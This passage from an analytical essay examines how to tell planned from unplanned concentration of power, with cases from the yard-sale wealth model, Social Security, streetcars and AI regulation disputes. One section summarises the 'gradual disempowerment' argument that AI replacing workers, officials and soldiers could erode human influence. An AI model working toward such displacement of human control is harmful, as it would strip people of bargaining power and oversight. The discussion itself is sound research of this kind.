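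We may not need a law's benefits to explain why it survives. Pierson calls institutions "sticky" when they persist even though they no longer work well. Once companies have hired testers and built laboratories around the rule, replacing it is expensive and everyone plans on it staying, so the three companies might never have to defend it.

Pierson is writing about formal political institutions. Inferring aims from effects is often safer with companies, because they usually want results and can see fairly quickly from their profits whether they are getting them. If a firm keeps a discount for ten years and the discount keeps winning customers, the firm probably meant it to do so. But the inference also requires that the company could predict the effects, and in AI that is the weak condition. A company that chose its research direction in 2016 could hardly have known who would be able to afford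 the necessary chips in 2026.

Pierson thinks functional reasoning, which asks what an institution does, is a good way to form hypotheses about where the institution came from. But he complains that political scientists often stop there.

### A fair game with one winner

Unequal outcomes can also grow without a plan, even if the benefits don't reinforce the causes. *One Hundred Years of Marxist Social Science*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson's summary of this idea: "History is the result of human action not of human design." The *yard-sale model*, which the physicist Anirban Chakraborti introduced in 2002, applies the idea to wealth.

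Two people start with 100 each. In each round they toss a fair coin for 20% of what the poorer one has. The first stake is 20, so one player moves ahead by 120 to 80. The second stake is 16. If the player who is behind wins it, the score becomes 104 to 96, so the first winner is still ahead even though each has won once. If the leader wins again, the score becomes 136 to 64.

Each player is as likely to win the stake as to lose it on each toss. But a loss of 20% followed by a gain of 20% leaves the poorer player with 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of what she had. As long as she remains the poorer player, she loses 4% of her money with every pair of one win and one loss, and 50 such pairs would leave her with about 13% of it. She would have to win roughly 55% of the tosses to break even.

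She may still have a lucky run and overtake her opponent, who is then in the same difficulty. But if they play long enough, one of them will end up with almost everything. Because the tosses are fair, each player's chance of being that person equals her current share of the money. It is 50% at the start, 60% for someone who has 120 of the 200, and 68% for someone who has 136.

A visitor who arrived late in the game would find one very rich player and one very poor one. If he looked up their past scores, he would see that the rich player's lead had mostly been growing for a long time. Neither a scheme nor skill produced that lead, though he might suspect one or the other.

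The model leaves out most of an economy, including work, invention, saving, taxes and growth. Real people can also refuse to keep betting a fifth of what they own. AI companies make large, risky bets, but unlike fair coin tosses, the results depend partly on how well the companies manage their money and research.

The model also takes its rules as given, and changing them changes the outcome. Suppose that after each toss both players pay 5% of their wealth into a pot and split the pot equally. The pot always holds 10, so each gets 5 back. A player with only 10 pays in 0.5 and receives 5, and nobody can finish a round with less than 5. One player can still become much richer than the other, but can no longer end up with almost everything. Someone who had the authority to impose this tax but decided not to would therefore affect how concentrated the wealth became, even without influencing the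 tosses. So the model shows that wealth can become concentrated without a planner, but we can't use it to determine whether any real concentration happened that way.

### Proposed mechanisms for AI

*Emergent concentration* occurs when the actions of many actors concentrate power, although none of them planned it. Several mechanisms might produce it in AI, and the simplest is the cost of training.

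A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $2 billion, a company with 500 million users pays $4 per user, and a company with 20 million pays $100. The larger company can charge less and still make money. Suppose that customers together pay $12 billion more than it costs to serve them. At most six companies can each recover $2 billion from that surplus. If the cost of training then triples to $6 billion while the surplus only doubles to $24 billion, at most four can recover their costs. Two of the six companies leave, and the other four need not have done anything to push them out.

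This mechanism works only if costs grow faster than the market does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how fast AI might develop and what problems that would cause, estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. The estimate is rough, and the plausible range for 2022 to 2024 is 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. But the paper also estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by about two-thirds each year. If both trends continued for three years, training a leading model would take about 90 times as much computation as it does now, while matching one of today's leading models would take about a twenty-seventh of what it does now.

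High training costs could therefore leave a few companies at the frontier while many more become able to offer what was impressive three years earlier. The power this gives the leading companies depends on how much customers and governments would lose by using an older model. A bank that wants letters summarised would probably lose very little, but an army might lose a great deal.

Data and distribution may give leading companies a further advantage. People who use a product reveal where it fails, the company fixes those failures, and the better product attracts more users. But a company rarely learns as much from its ten-millionth complaint as from its thousandth, so a smaller rival may soon have enough data, and it can also buy data or generate it with other models. A company that already supplies millions of people with phones or office software can put an assistant in front of them at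 almost no cost. This advantage seems more durable than the one from data, but it is less clearly unplanned, since a company has to decide whether to make its own assistant the default or to shut others out.

Racing can drive up costs even when every company would prefer a slower pace. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to race or slow down. Each earns 5 if both slow down and 3 if both race. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. Each laboratory earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 3. A third laboratory that can't afford to keep up closes. The industry becomes more concentrated, and even the survivors are worse off than if they had all slowed down.

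The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. Elster describes the Assurance Game, in which people are willing to cooperate as long as they expect others to do the same. If racing alone earned only 4, perhaps because customers distrusted a laboratory that took risks by itself, each laboratory would rather slow down if it expected the other to do so. The obstacle would then be a lack of trust, which an agreement with inspections might overcome. An executive who says the company has no choice but to race is making a claim about these payoffs. Governments can change them, and a company that lobbies against such a change helps keep the race going.

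Rapid technological change could also weaken the institutions that would normally break up concentrated power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while human thought and official schedules would not speed up as much. At that rate, a five-year competition inquiry would deliver its findings after fifty years' worth of change at the earlier pace. The companies under investigation would gain from the delay even if they had done nothing to slow the inquiry. But officials could also use AI to work faster, and companies have to wait for planning permission and new power lines too.

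Another mechanism would concentrate income even if no AI company became dominant. If AI can do most jobs, income will move from people who work to people who own machines, buildings and shares, and capital is much more concentrated than wages. Suppose the richest tenth of a country earns 25% of all wages and owns 70% of all capital. When wages make up 60% of national income, the richest tenth receives 43% of the total. If wages fall to 20% and nothing else changes, it receives 61%, even if nobody in that group buys more shares or seeks favours.

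Automation can keep wages down without the owners of capital intending it. Each company replaces workers because doing so saves it money. One company's decision hardly affects the general level of wages, so the benefit to owners as a class gives it no extra reason to automate. In an essay in Roemer's collection, Elster discusses a Marxist explanation of labour-saving machinery similar to the claim that owners automate to keep wages down, and objects that capital has no "eyes that see and hands that move". Owners could automate for that purpose if they acted together, but anyone who claims this would have to show that they did.

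Employers may not even benefit as a class. Elster credits Marx with seeing that every employer wants low wages for his own workers but high wages for other employers' workers, who are his customers. If all employers automate at once, they may run short of buyers. The forecast may also be wrong because new technology has often created jobs as well as destroying them, and because pension funds or public investment funds could spread ownership more widely. Taxes could also redistribute the income afterwards, as in the yard-sale game.

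### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose power without anyone planning it. In their account, economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill most of these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after the people who used to fill them.

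Power could concentrate entirely through sensible decisions, without any person or AI system plotting it. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The government then collects less tax from wages and more from companies that run AI, so it gives more attention to what those companies want and less to schools. People get more of their news, entertainment and advice from AI, which influences what they ask of the government. Each change makes the others easier, and by the time most people object, they may have little bargaining power left.

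Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with humanity's loss of influence rather than the transfer of power to a small group. Rich owners might do very well at first. But if companies run by AI outperform those whose owners insist on making decisions themselves, the owners will also come under pressure to stop deciding, and they could lose in the end. Inferring from their early gains that they arranged the whole process would therefore imply that they planned their own loss.

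Elster's objection to Foucault doesn't apply to this account, because Kulveit and colleagues can say who acts at each stage and why. But their argument is largely conceptual, and it is hard to know how strong each link would be.

One of the doubtful links is between being needed and being looked after. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway's government earns a lot from oil and remains thoroughly democratic. Defenders of the link can answer that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, that many governments that live on oil money listen to their citizens much less, and that pensioners have working children who would object if the state abandoned them. These replies suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that helped create them, but we don't know for how long.

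Critics can also ask why people would let this happen. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, people could use them to spot the danger, organise and demand protection while they still have votes. The objection seems strong where a single country can act alone. It is weaker if any country that slows down falls behind its rivals, because everyone might then see the problem and still fail to agree on a remedy. If somebody prevented people from stopping the process, it would no longer be wholly unplanned.

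### Starting a trend and keeping it going

A group may fight to continue a trend that it did nothing to start. Elster's requirement of feedback separates starting a trend from sustaining it. He points out that even when a benefit feeds back to sustain a practice, something else must have caused the practice in the first place. For example, a child first cries from pain, and only later cries because crying brought attention.

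Cohen allows for a similar change over time. In his version of Marx's theory, an economic system arises because it helps production grow, but it can outlive its usefulness because the class it empowers keeps control. The ruling class's interest would then explain why the system lasted, but not why it began.

Suppose one player in the yard-sale game leads the other 170 to 30, entirely through coin tosses. The town then proposes the 5% tax, and the richer player bribes an official to block it. His lead was luck until then, but the bribe makes him a driver of the concentration, which would have been markedly weaker without it. He still didn't scheme his way to 170, though having won it fairly doesn't excuse the bribe.

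An industry's history can be divided by date in the same way. High training costs might reduce ten AI companies to four without any of the four intending it. If costs later fell and the four lobbied for a licensing rule to keep newcomers out, they would help cause the concentration from then on. If a critic says only that "the companies concentrated the market", the companies can defend themselves by describing the first period and ignoring the second. The critic should say when the companies began to act and how concentrated the market would have become if they had not.

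Continued benefit doesn't show that the beneficiaries started a trend or are maintaining it. The four companies might keep their position because costs never fall, or because customers find switching too much trouble. To show that the companies are maintaining the trend, we need evidence that they acted to sustain it, or at least were ready to act if it faltered. On the other hand, people who inherit an advantage may have predecessors who built it on purpose, as Lukes and Haglund's mine owners may have had.

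### Why "nobody planned it" needs evidence too

The claim that many separate decisions concentrated power, without a plan, is a claim about history. It can be false, so it needs evidence, though people who reject conspiracy theories sometimes treat it as the default. For example, a cartel's prices can look just like those of independent companies with similar costs, and while the cartel stays secret, an economist may be able to explain the prices quite well without assuming collusion.

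A plausible account of how power could concentrate without a plan doesn't show that it did. Suppose that rising costs alone would have had an 80% chance of producing today's level of concentration, and that a deliberate campaign to exclude rivals would have had the same chance. Then the level of concentration gives us no reason to prefer either explanation. This is true however well a model of rising costs reproduces the market shares, because the campaign would have been just as likely to produce them.

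The two explanations can also both be true. Companies can exclude rivals in a market that high costs would have concentrated anyway, and this may be easier because few rivals are left. Evidence of high costs therefore doesn't clear the companies, although they may be responsible for less of the concentration. In AI, power could gradually concentrate without anyone intending it, and someone could then deliberately seize control when most of that power was already concentrated.

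Someone who says that nobody planned the concentration should identify who acted, what they wanted and how their actions added up, as Elster asks of functional explanations. The account should also have testable consequences. If high training costs are responsible, other industries with similar costs should have become concentrated even where the leading firms did nothing to exclude rivals. Companies that left the market should have done so because they ran out of money for training, not because a competitor's contracts cut off their access to chips or customers. And if training becomes much cheaper for newcomers, the number of companies at the frontier should rise, unless someone acts to prevent it.

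## Evidence that separates intended from incidental benefit

To tell whether a trend was planned or unplanned, we need evidence that is more probable under one explanation than the other. The *likelihood ratio* measures how many times more probable it is. If a director is three times as likely to visit a minister when her company is lobbying as when it isn't, her visit has a likelihood ratio of 3 as evidence of lobbying. Even evidence that looks suspicious doesn't help us choose if its ratio is 1, because it is equally probable under both explanations.

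### How much a gain proves

Imagine 10,000 groups, each of which might have driven some trend. Suppose 20% of them did, and 95% of these drivers gained from it. Of the other groups, 60% gained anyway, because large trends have many beneficiaries. Suppose also that a search for plans written before the trend began would find one for 30% of the drivers and 2% of the others. These numbers are illustrative.

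| What we learn about a group | Drivers | Others | Chance that it drove the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| It lost | 100 | 3,200 | 3% |
| It gained | 1,900 | 4,800 | 28% |
| It gained, and we find an earlier plan | 570 | 96 | 86% |
| It gained, and we search but find no plan | 1,330 | 4,704 | 22% |

The gain has a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6, so it raises the probability that the benefit was intended only from 20% to 28%. The plan has a likelihood ratio of 30/2, or 15, and raises that probability from 28% to 86%.

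Even the small rise to 28% disappears if we began to suspect the group because it gained. Our 20% then already takes the gain into account, so treating the gain as further evidence would count it twice. Because we would have picked only a group that gained, we were certain to see a gain whether or not the group drove the trend. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 20%.

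The plan's value as evidence depends heavily on the estimate that only 2% of groups that drove nothing would have one. In an industry where founders routinely promise investors that they will take over the world, that share might be perhaps 15%, and finding a plan would then raise the probability from 28% to only 44%. It also matters whether the plan proposes to cause a trend, for example by suggesting ways to push wages down, or only to exploit one, for example by suggesting a factory to take advantage of the falling wages it predicts.

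A plan is more direct evidence of intent than of causation. The 96 groups in the table that had plans but drove nothing all wanted something that would have happened without them.

### Which evidence bears on cause and which on intent

Suppose a country makes pasteurisation compulsory, and over the next ten years most of its small dairies close because they can't afford the equipment. One large dairy takes over their customers. The table lists evidence that could help show whether the large dairy drove the closures and whether it meant to.

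| Evidence | Mainly bears on | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims recorded beforehand | Intent | An old board paper proposes using a safety rule to close small dairies | Companies write many plans that they never carry out |
| Timing | Cause | The government proposes the rule soon after the dairy starts lobbying | An outbreak of disease may have prompted both |
| Action that was costly unless the outcome followed | Intent | The dairy spends more on the campaign than it could recover if its rivals survived | It may have misjudged the costs |
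| Opposition overcome | Cause | Ministers want to exempt small dairies, and give way after the dairy objects | Ministers may have had another reason to change their minds |
| Rejected alternatives | Intent | The dairy opposes an equally safe rule that small dairies could afford | The alternative may have had a different drawback |
| Concealment | Intent | The dairy secretly pays for a parents' campaign for safe milk | It may be hiding something else, or avoiding embarrassment |
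| Variation between places | Cause | Small dairies survive in provinces where the large dairy has no influence | Those provinces may have cheaper equipment or richer farmers |

Timing is stronger evidence against an accusation than for it. If the small dairies began closing five years before the large one took any interest in the rule, that seriously weakens the accusation. Closures that began afterwards support it less, because many other things also began in that period and could have caused them.

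Evidence that a group overcame opposition resembles Dowding's test of whether a group can respond to a challenge, but it is more useful here because it concerns this trend instead of the group's power in general. Neither helps when nobody opposed the group, so we then have to compare places or periods in which the group's influence differed.

People probably overrate concealment more than any other evidence of intent. Its value depends on how often innocent groups conceal things, and companies keep secrets constantly. Hiding who paid for a campaign is stronger evidence than hiding next year's prices, because fewer companies do it without a reason related to the campaign.

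### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists who study a single case often use *process tracing*, which means checking whether each step an explanation requires took place. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) describes several tests for this.

An explanation has to pass a *hoop test* to stay in contention, but passing adds little support. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the right city on the day, but so were many other people. Passing a *smoking gun test* strongly supports an explanation, while failing it does little to weaken it. Finding a suspect holding a smoking gun over the body is strong evidence of guilt, but most murderers are never found like that.

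In the illustrative numbers above, gaining from a trend is a hoop test, because failing it lowers the probability that a group drove the trend from 20% to 3%, while passing it raises the probability only to 28%. The written plan is a smoking gun test, because finding one raises the probability from 28% to 86%, while failing to find one lowers it only to 22%. Inferring that a group drove a trend because it gained from it therefore treats a hoop test as a smoking gun test.

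The strength of a test also depends on how thoroughly we can search. Suppose a court gives investigators a company's entire archive, so that they would find a plan for 90% of drivers instead of 30%. Finding nothing would then lower the probability that the company was a driver from 28% to about 4%. A failure to find a plan is therefore much stronger evidence when investigators have read all the company's letters than when they have read only its press releases.

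### What American antitrust law adds to parallel conduct

Antitrust judges regularly face a version of the benefit inference. Several companies raise their prices at about the same time and profit, and customers accuse them of conspiring. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements in restraint of trade, so companies that merely watch one another and act alike haven't broken it. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that parallel conduct does not by itself prove an agreement, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) it held that a complaint must allege more than parallel conduct to avoid dismissal.

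Lawyers call the additional evidence *plus factors*. The federal appeals court in *In re Flat Glass* (2004) named three: a motive to conspire, conduct that would be against a company's interest if it acted alone, and the kind of evidence that conspirators usually leave.

The court was wary of the first two in an industry with few sellers, because there they are almost as likely without an agreement as with one. The same reasoning applies well beyond antitrust. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner could win customers by cutting prices but knows the other would match the cut within the hour, so both keep their prices high. They share a motive for high prices, and each seems to be passing up sales, even if they have never spoken to each other.

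*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) gives an example of better evidence. The manager of a chain of cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they make other cinemas charge a minimum price for films that his own had already shown. Each letter named all eight as recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. Each also knew that accepting it would be risky unless the others did too. The distributors accepted important parts of the demand, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired.

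Plus factors can show that companies acted together, which helps with the problem of treating many companies as a single actor, but they don't show what the joint action caused. A cartel can meet every month and still have little effect on prices if a shortage would have raised them anyway.

### Employers and the Social Security Act

The Social Security Act of 1935 created national old-age insurance in the United States and led the states to set up unemployment insurance, both funded by payroll taxes. By 1955, many large employers were benefiting from the Act. A company that had promised its workers a pension of $100 a month could, for example, count a government pension of $40 towards that and pay only $60. The early pensioners also received far more than they and their employers had paid in taxes, so the government was in effect subsidising the company's promise. Someone who judged the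 Act's origins in 1955 by who benefited might well have concluded that big business was behind it.

In *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002), Hacker and Pierson argue that most of big business fought the Social Security Act of 1935. They blame the long dispute over employers' role on three errors by researchers. Researchers infer that employers influenced a law because it matches their interests, even though the match appeared only later. They confuse what employers asked for with what employers wanted. They also look for only one mechanism of influence, usually lobbying, when there are several.

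The pension example illustrates the first error. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who advised the government on the plans, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like the Act. The National Association of Manufacturers opposed it from the start. Most of the employers' gains came from later events. Companies redesigned their pension schemes around the new law, a 1942 act wrote favourable tax treatment of such schemes into law, and wartime wage controls encouraged employers to offer pensions instead of higher pay. So employers' support was more a result of the Act than a cause of it. Even in 1939, a *Fortune* survey found that only 24% of executives wanted to keep Social Security as it was, although only 17% wanted to repeal it.

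What employers said at the time can mislead us too, because people who expect to lose often ask for the least bad outcome. Hacker and Pierson imagine two groups at opposite ends of a range of policies. If every option under discussion lies near one end, the group at the other end may win the vote and still be weaker. Robert Lund, who chaired the manufacturers' association, described this position to a private meeting in October 1934, saying that the government's business advisers were inclined "to support something which they themselves don't believe in". We would expect public support both from employers who were in control and from those making the best of a defeat, so such support hardly helps us tell them apart. Lund's private remark is much better evidence, since he had little reason to pretend to his allies that business was weak.

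The neglected mechanism is investors' structural power over governments. Hacker and Pierson argue that this power was especially strong before 1929, when social policy belonged mostly to the states, because a company can move to another state more easily than to another country. To test this, they look at which laws passed and where. Laws compensating workers for workplace injuries, which most employers wanted, spread rapidly after 1910. Minimum wages for women threatened to raise costs, and only 15 states and the District of Columbia adopted them. Massachusetts was the only state in the industrial Midwest and Northeast to do so, and it relied on publicity instead of penalties.

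Between 1902 and 1927, education and roads, which businesses found useful, rose from 41.5% to 52.1% of American state and local spending, while welfare fell from 3.3% to 1.9%. A general dislike of government spending alone would not explain this shift.

This is a good example of evidence from variation, though industrial states differed from the others in more than their employers. The sociologist Theda Skocpol, whom Hacker and Pierson quote, notes that the main trade unions usually opposed minimum wage laws there too. Tests of structural power on other policies have also given mixed results. *Bringing Power Back In* (Paster 2015) describes an American study in which corporate tax cuts were associated with business campaign money but not with falling investment. Another study of 16 rich democracies found that low investment did lead to cuts, but the effect was small.

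The political scientist Peter Swenson disagrees with Hacker and Pierson about the 1935 laws. His *Arranged Alliance* argues that the reformers expected many businesses to support the laws once they were in force. Employers who paid decent wages hated being undercut by "chiselers", competitors who paid as little as they could, and the new laws would make the chiselers pay more. The reformers had also learned from earlier reforms not to take organised business opposition too seriously. Swenson (2004), in *Varieties of Capitalist Interests*, adds that the Democrats who passed the laws depended on capitalists for money, which would be surprising if they had simply defied business.

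If Swenson is right, it was the reformers who intended employers to gain from the law. An investigator could then prove that the law was designed to benefit business and still be wrong to conclude that business designed it.

The most direct evidence for Swenson's account is a remark by Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, that violent opposition from employers or workers would probably mean trouble later. But in the same statement Witte said that unemployment insurance could very probably get through Congress without the support of a single employer. Anyone drafting a controversial law would want to avoid trouble, so the remark is only slightly more likely if Swenson's account is right than if a rival account is.

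Hacker and Pierson also offer a fairly good hoop test. If reformers had designed old-age insurance to please companies with pension schemes, we would expect them to have studied those schemes, but Witte reported that his committee paid little attention to them. Outside the railways, such schemes probably covered no more than 5% of the civilian workforce. Swenson's account looks stronger for unemployment insurance and labour standards, where an employer could gain from a rival's higher costs without having a scheme of its own.

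In a third account, the plans came from a moderate minority of big companies. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, relies on foundation archives and on confidential newsletters from Industrial Relations Counselors, a small research organisation that John D. Rockefeller Jr. funded. He reports that the companies' plans match the final Act well. He also thinks that liberals, who want the credit, and conservatives, who want someone to blame, both have reasons to remember the Act as a liberal achievement.

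Hacker and Pierson answer that two reformers in Wisconsin had worked out the main device for unemployment insurance in 1933, well before the government hired Rockefeller's experts. The government did not set up its advisory council, which included five employers, until most of the drafting was done. Employers also pressed for three changes and got none of them. The most serious was the Clark amendment, which would have exempted companies with their own pension schemes. It passed the Senate but failed because the president and the House negotiators opposed it.

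These defeats are weaker evidence than they seem. By Hacker and Pierson's own reasoning, a group can lose fights over details after it has chosen the options, and Domhoff says the moderates had done this. The timing is stronger evidence against Domhoff's account, but it concerns unemployment insurance, where he agrees that the Wisconsin group beat the moderates on several points. The dispute is therefore mainly about old-age pensions. A general match between a company's plan and the law doesn't settle it, because both could have drawn on the same European schemes. An unusual detail that appeared first in the plan and later in the law would be much stronger evidence that the plan influenced the law.

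Employers as a class probably did not drive the Act, though a few companies may have shaped the part they cared about most. Even if they did, we would still have to explain why they wanted that law. Münnich (2011), in *Interest-Seeking as Sense-Making*, points out that price regulation or public works would also have addressed the problem employers faced in the Depression. Because their financial interests were compatible with all of these policies, he attributes some employers' turn to unemployment insurance partly to ideas that had become respectable among them in the 1920s.

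### Gilens and Page on who gets their way

Researchers can also study many policies at once, so that the peculiarities of any one law matter less. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans about proposed changes in national policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile of income, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

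Taken separately, the opinions of affluent and middle-income people both predicted what the government did. But the two groups usually wanted similar things, so either could have been getting its way only because it agreed with the other. Gilens and Page therefore put both groups' opinions into one statistical model, together with the positions of organised interest groups, and measured everything on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated effect of affluent opinion was 0.76, and that of middle-income opinion was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

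If that is right, middle-income Americans often succeed through what Barry called luck. They get what they want because richer people want it too.

Critics replied by looking at the proposals on which the two groups disagreed. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. If the two groups were equally likely to win each case, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

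The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. The critics count only whether a majority of each group favours a proposal. They therefore treat 52% support among the rich and 49% among the middle as a conflict, although the two groups barely differ. If 90% of the rich and 55% of the middle favour a proposal, that counts as agreement, even though the stronger support among the rich may be why it passes. Gilens and Page's model uses these differences in the level of support. But it has to separate two sets of opinions that move closely together, and surveys measure both with error. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that a model of this kind can badly underestimate the influence of the middle.

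The affluent probably do have more influence, but the conclusion that everyone else has almost none is much less secure. The 185 disagreements are a reason to hesitate before saying that the rich simply rule. In many of them, the winners also only wanted policy to stay the same. Most proposals fail, so a group that opposes change will often win without doing anything.

Both sides of this argument study proposals that had become prominent enough for pollsters to ask about. Pierson (2015) argues in *Goodbye to Pluralism?* that political scientists have missed unequal influence because they looked in the wrong places. The richest 0.01% of Americans gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012, yet studies kept finding little connection between money and votes in Congress. One large study of lobbying found "virtually no linkage" between a group's resources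 and the outcome. Money may matter most before a vote, by determining what Congress discusses. This is plausible, but it faces the same difficulty as the neo-elitists' claims about suppressed issues, so a critic who makes this claim should name the proposals that money kept off the agenda.

Even a perfect estimate of influence would be weak evidence about intent. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012. Most such households have no plan for national policy, and the model doesn't show how their opinions influence policy. Politicians may come from similar backgrounds and share their views, or may listen to donors who happen to agree with them.

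### General Motors and the streetcars

Many American cities replaced their electric streetcars with buses between the 1920s and the 1950s. General Motors made buses, as well as the cars that people bought when public transport got worse. In 1974 Bradford Snell, a lawyer working for a U.S. Senate subcommittee, accused the company of helping to replace more than 100 electric transit systems in 45 cities as part of a campaign to make Americans dependent on cars and buses.

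This accusation is stronger than most because there was a conspiracy. General Motors, Firestone, Standard Oil of California, Phillips Petroleum and Mack Trucks invested in National City Lines, a company that bought up local transit systems. In return, National City Lines and its affiliates agreed to buy their buses, fuel and tyres from the investors. According to the government, the contracts also restricted the purchase of vehicles that ran on anything but petrol. In 1949 a federal jury in Chicago convicted the companies of conspiring to monopolise the sale of these supplies to the transit systems, but acquitted them of conspiring to gain control of transit companies. The judge fined General Motors $5,000, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 1951.

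The contracts are nearly conclusive evidence of an intention to lock in customers. They are also some evidence of an intention to get rid of streetcars, since a transit system that runs on electricity buys no petrol. But the jury did not have to decide why streetcars declined on either count, and the evidence on that question mostly points to other causes.

The timing counts against Snell's account. National City Lines was founded in 1936, but by 1919 so many streetcar companies were already in financial trouble that President Wilson appointed a commission to investigate. Many cities had held fares at five cents while wages and prices rose steeply during the First World War. Streetcar companies often had to pay for paving the road around their tracks, and the growing number of cars took their passengers and blocked the streetcars.

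The comparison between places is worse for Snell's argument, because streetcars also disappeared where National City Lines did not own them. Detroit ran its last streetcar in 1956 and Chicago in 1958, both under public authorities. London gave up its trams in 1952, and Glasgow, the last big British city to run them, in 1962. Los Angeles, the city most often linked to the conspiracy, kept some streetcars until 1963. National City Lines had bought the city's main streetcar system in 1945 and ordered new streetcars for it in 1948, which would be odd if the company's only purpose was to destroy them. Snell's defenders could reply that the order came after the 1947 indictment, when the company had a reason to look innocent. They could also say that General Motors could influence American cities where it owned nothing, and it did sell buses to many of them, but neither reply explains why Glasgow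 gave up its trams.

The conviction does little to show whether streetcars would otherwise have survived. General Motors would have been about as likely to sign exclusive contracts to supply buses if the streetcars were healthy as if they were already failing. The company probably did not drive the national decline, which would have been about as steep without it, but it may have driven the decline in particular cities. To find out, a historian could compare when streetcars stopped running in cities where National City Lines took over and in cities of similar size and finances that it never entered. If the first group lost their streetcars several years earlier, General Motors and its partners would be responsible for the earlier loss.

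## Testing claims about AI companies, regulation and computing power

Historians have had decades to study General Motors and the streetcars, while most of the AI companies' internal documents are recent and still private. Some evidence is still available on four common accusations: that leading laboratories promote safety rules to shut out rivals, that warnings of catastrophe serve to distract people from present harms, that large firms deliberately concentrate computing power and capital, and that AI companies' founders wanted personal control.

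### Safety rules and smaller rivals

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay, quoted by 404 Media, that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature". He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

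Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks made a claim about cause, that Anthropic drove the state laws, and a claim about intent, that it used fear to get laws that would serve its own interests. The rival explanation is that Anthropic's leaders think advanced AI is dangerous and want rules for that reason, even if some of them also suit the company.

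The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman defended the company and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge. The denials are weak evidence, since Anthropic would have denied the charge whether or not it was true. Amodei's argument that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers is more useful, because a company has little reason to harm its customers. This doesn't apply, however, to a start-up that trains a competing model.

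The companies' positions on particular bills are better evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, supported it. The governor vetoed the bill but signed a milder one a year later, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

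It is hard to find a common strategy in this. If SB 1047 would have protected the leading laboratories from newcomers, all of them stood to gain, yet three of the largest developers fought it. AI Now accuses the industry of presenting regulation as a barrier to innovation in order to escape it, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's accusation. Laye likewise found that the largest firms were the ones asking for lighter rules. Sacks and AI Now could both be right about different companies, but not about the industry as a whole.

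The companies' political spending is also divided. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million that opposes supporters of state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group on the other side. Meta spent roughly $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals show that the companies care about policy, but not which policies they lobbied for, so Anthropic's $3 million isn't evidence for Sacks's claim unless we know what its lobbyists said.

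The exemptions for small companies count against his account of Anthropic's aims. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million, so those duties can't force a smaller start-up to close. A company that supported the bill to stop newcomers should have wanted to remove the revenue threshold, but Amodei cited the threshold in the bill's favour. This would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had proposed the threshold itself, because a company that disliked the exemption might still accept it to get the bill passed.

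A threshold can also leave the largest companies with an advantage over those just above it. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, and 0.05% for one earning $10 billion. Losing 1% of revenue would be a nuisance, but it is unlikely to ruin a company that can afford to train a model covered by the regulation.

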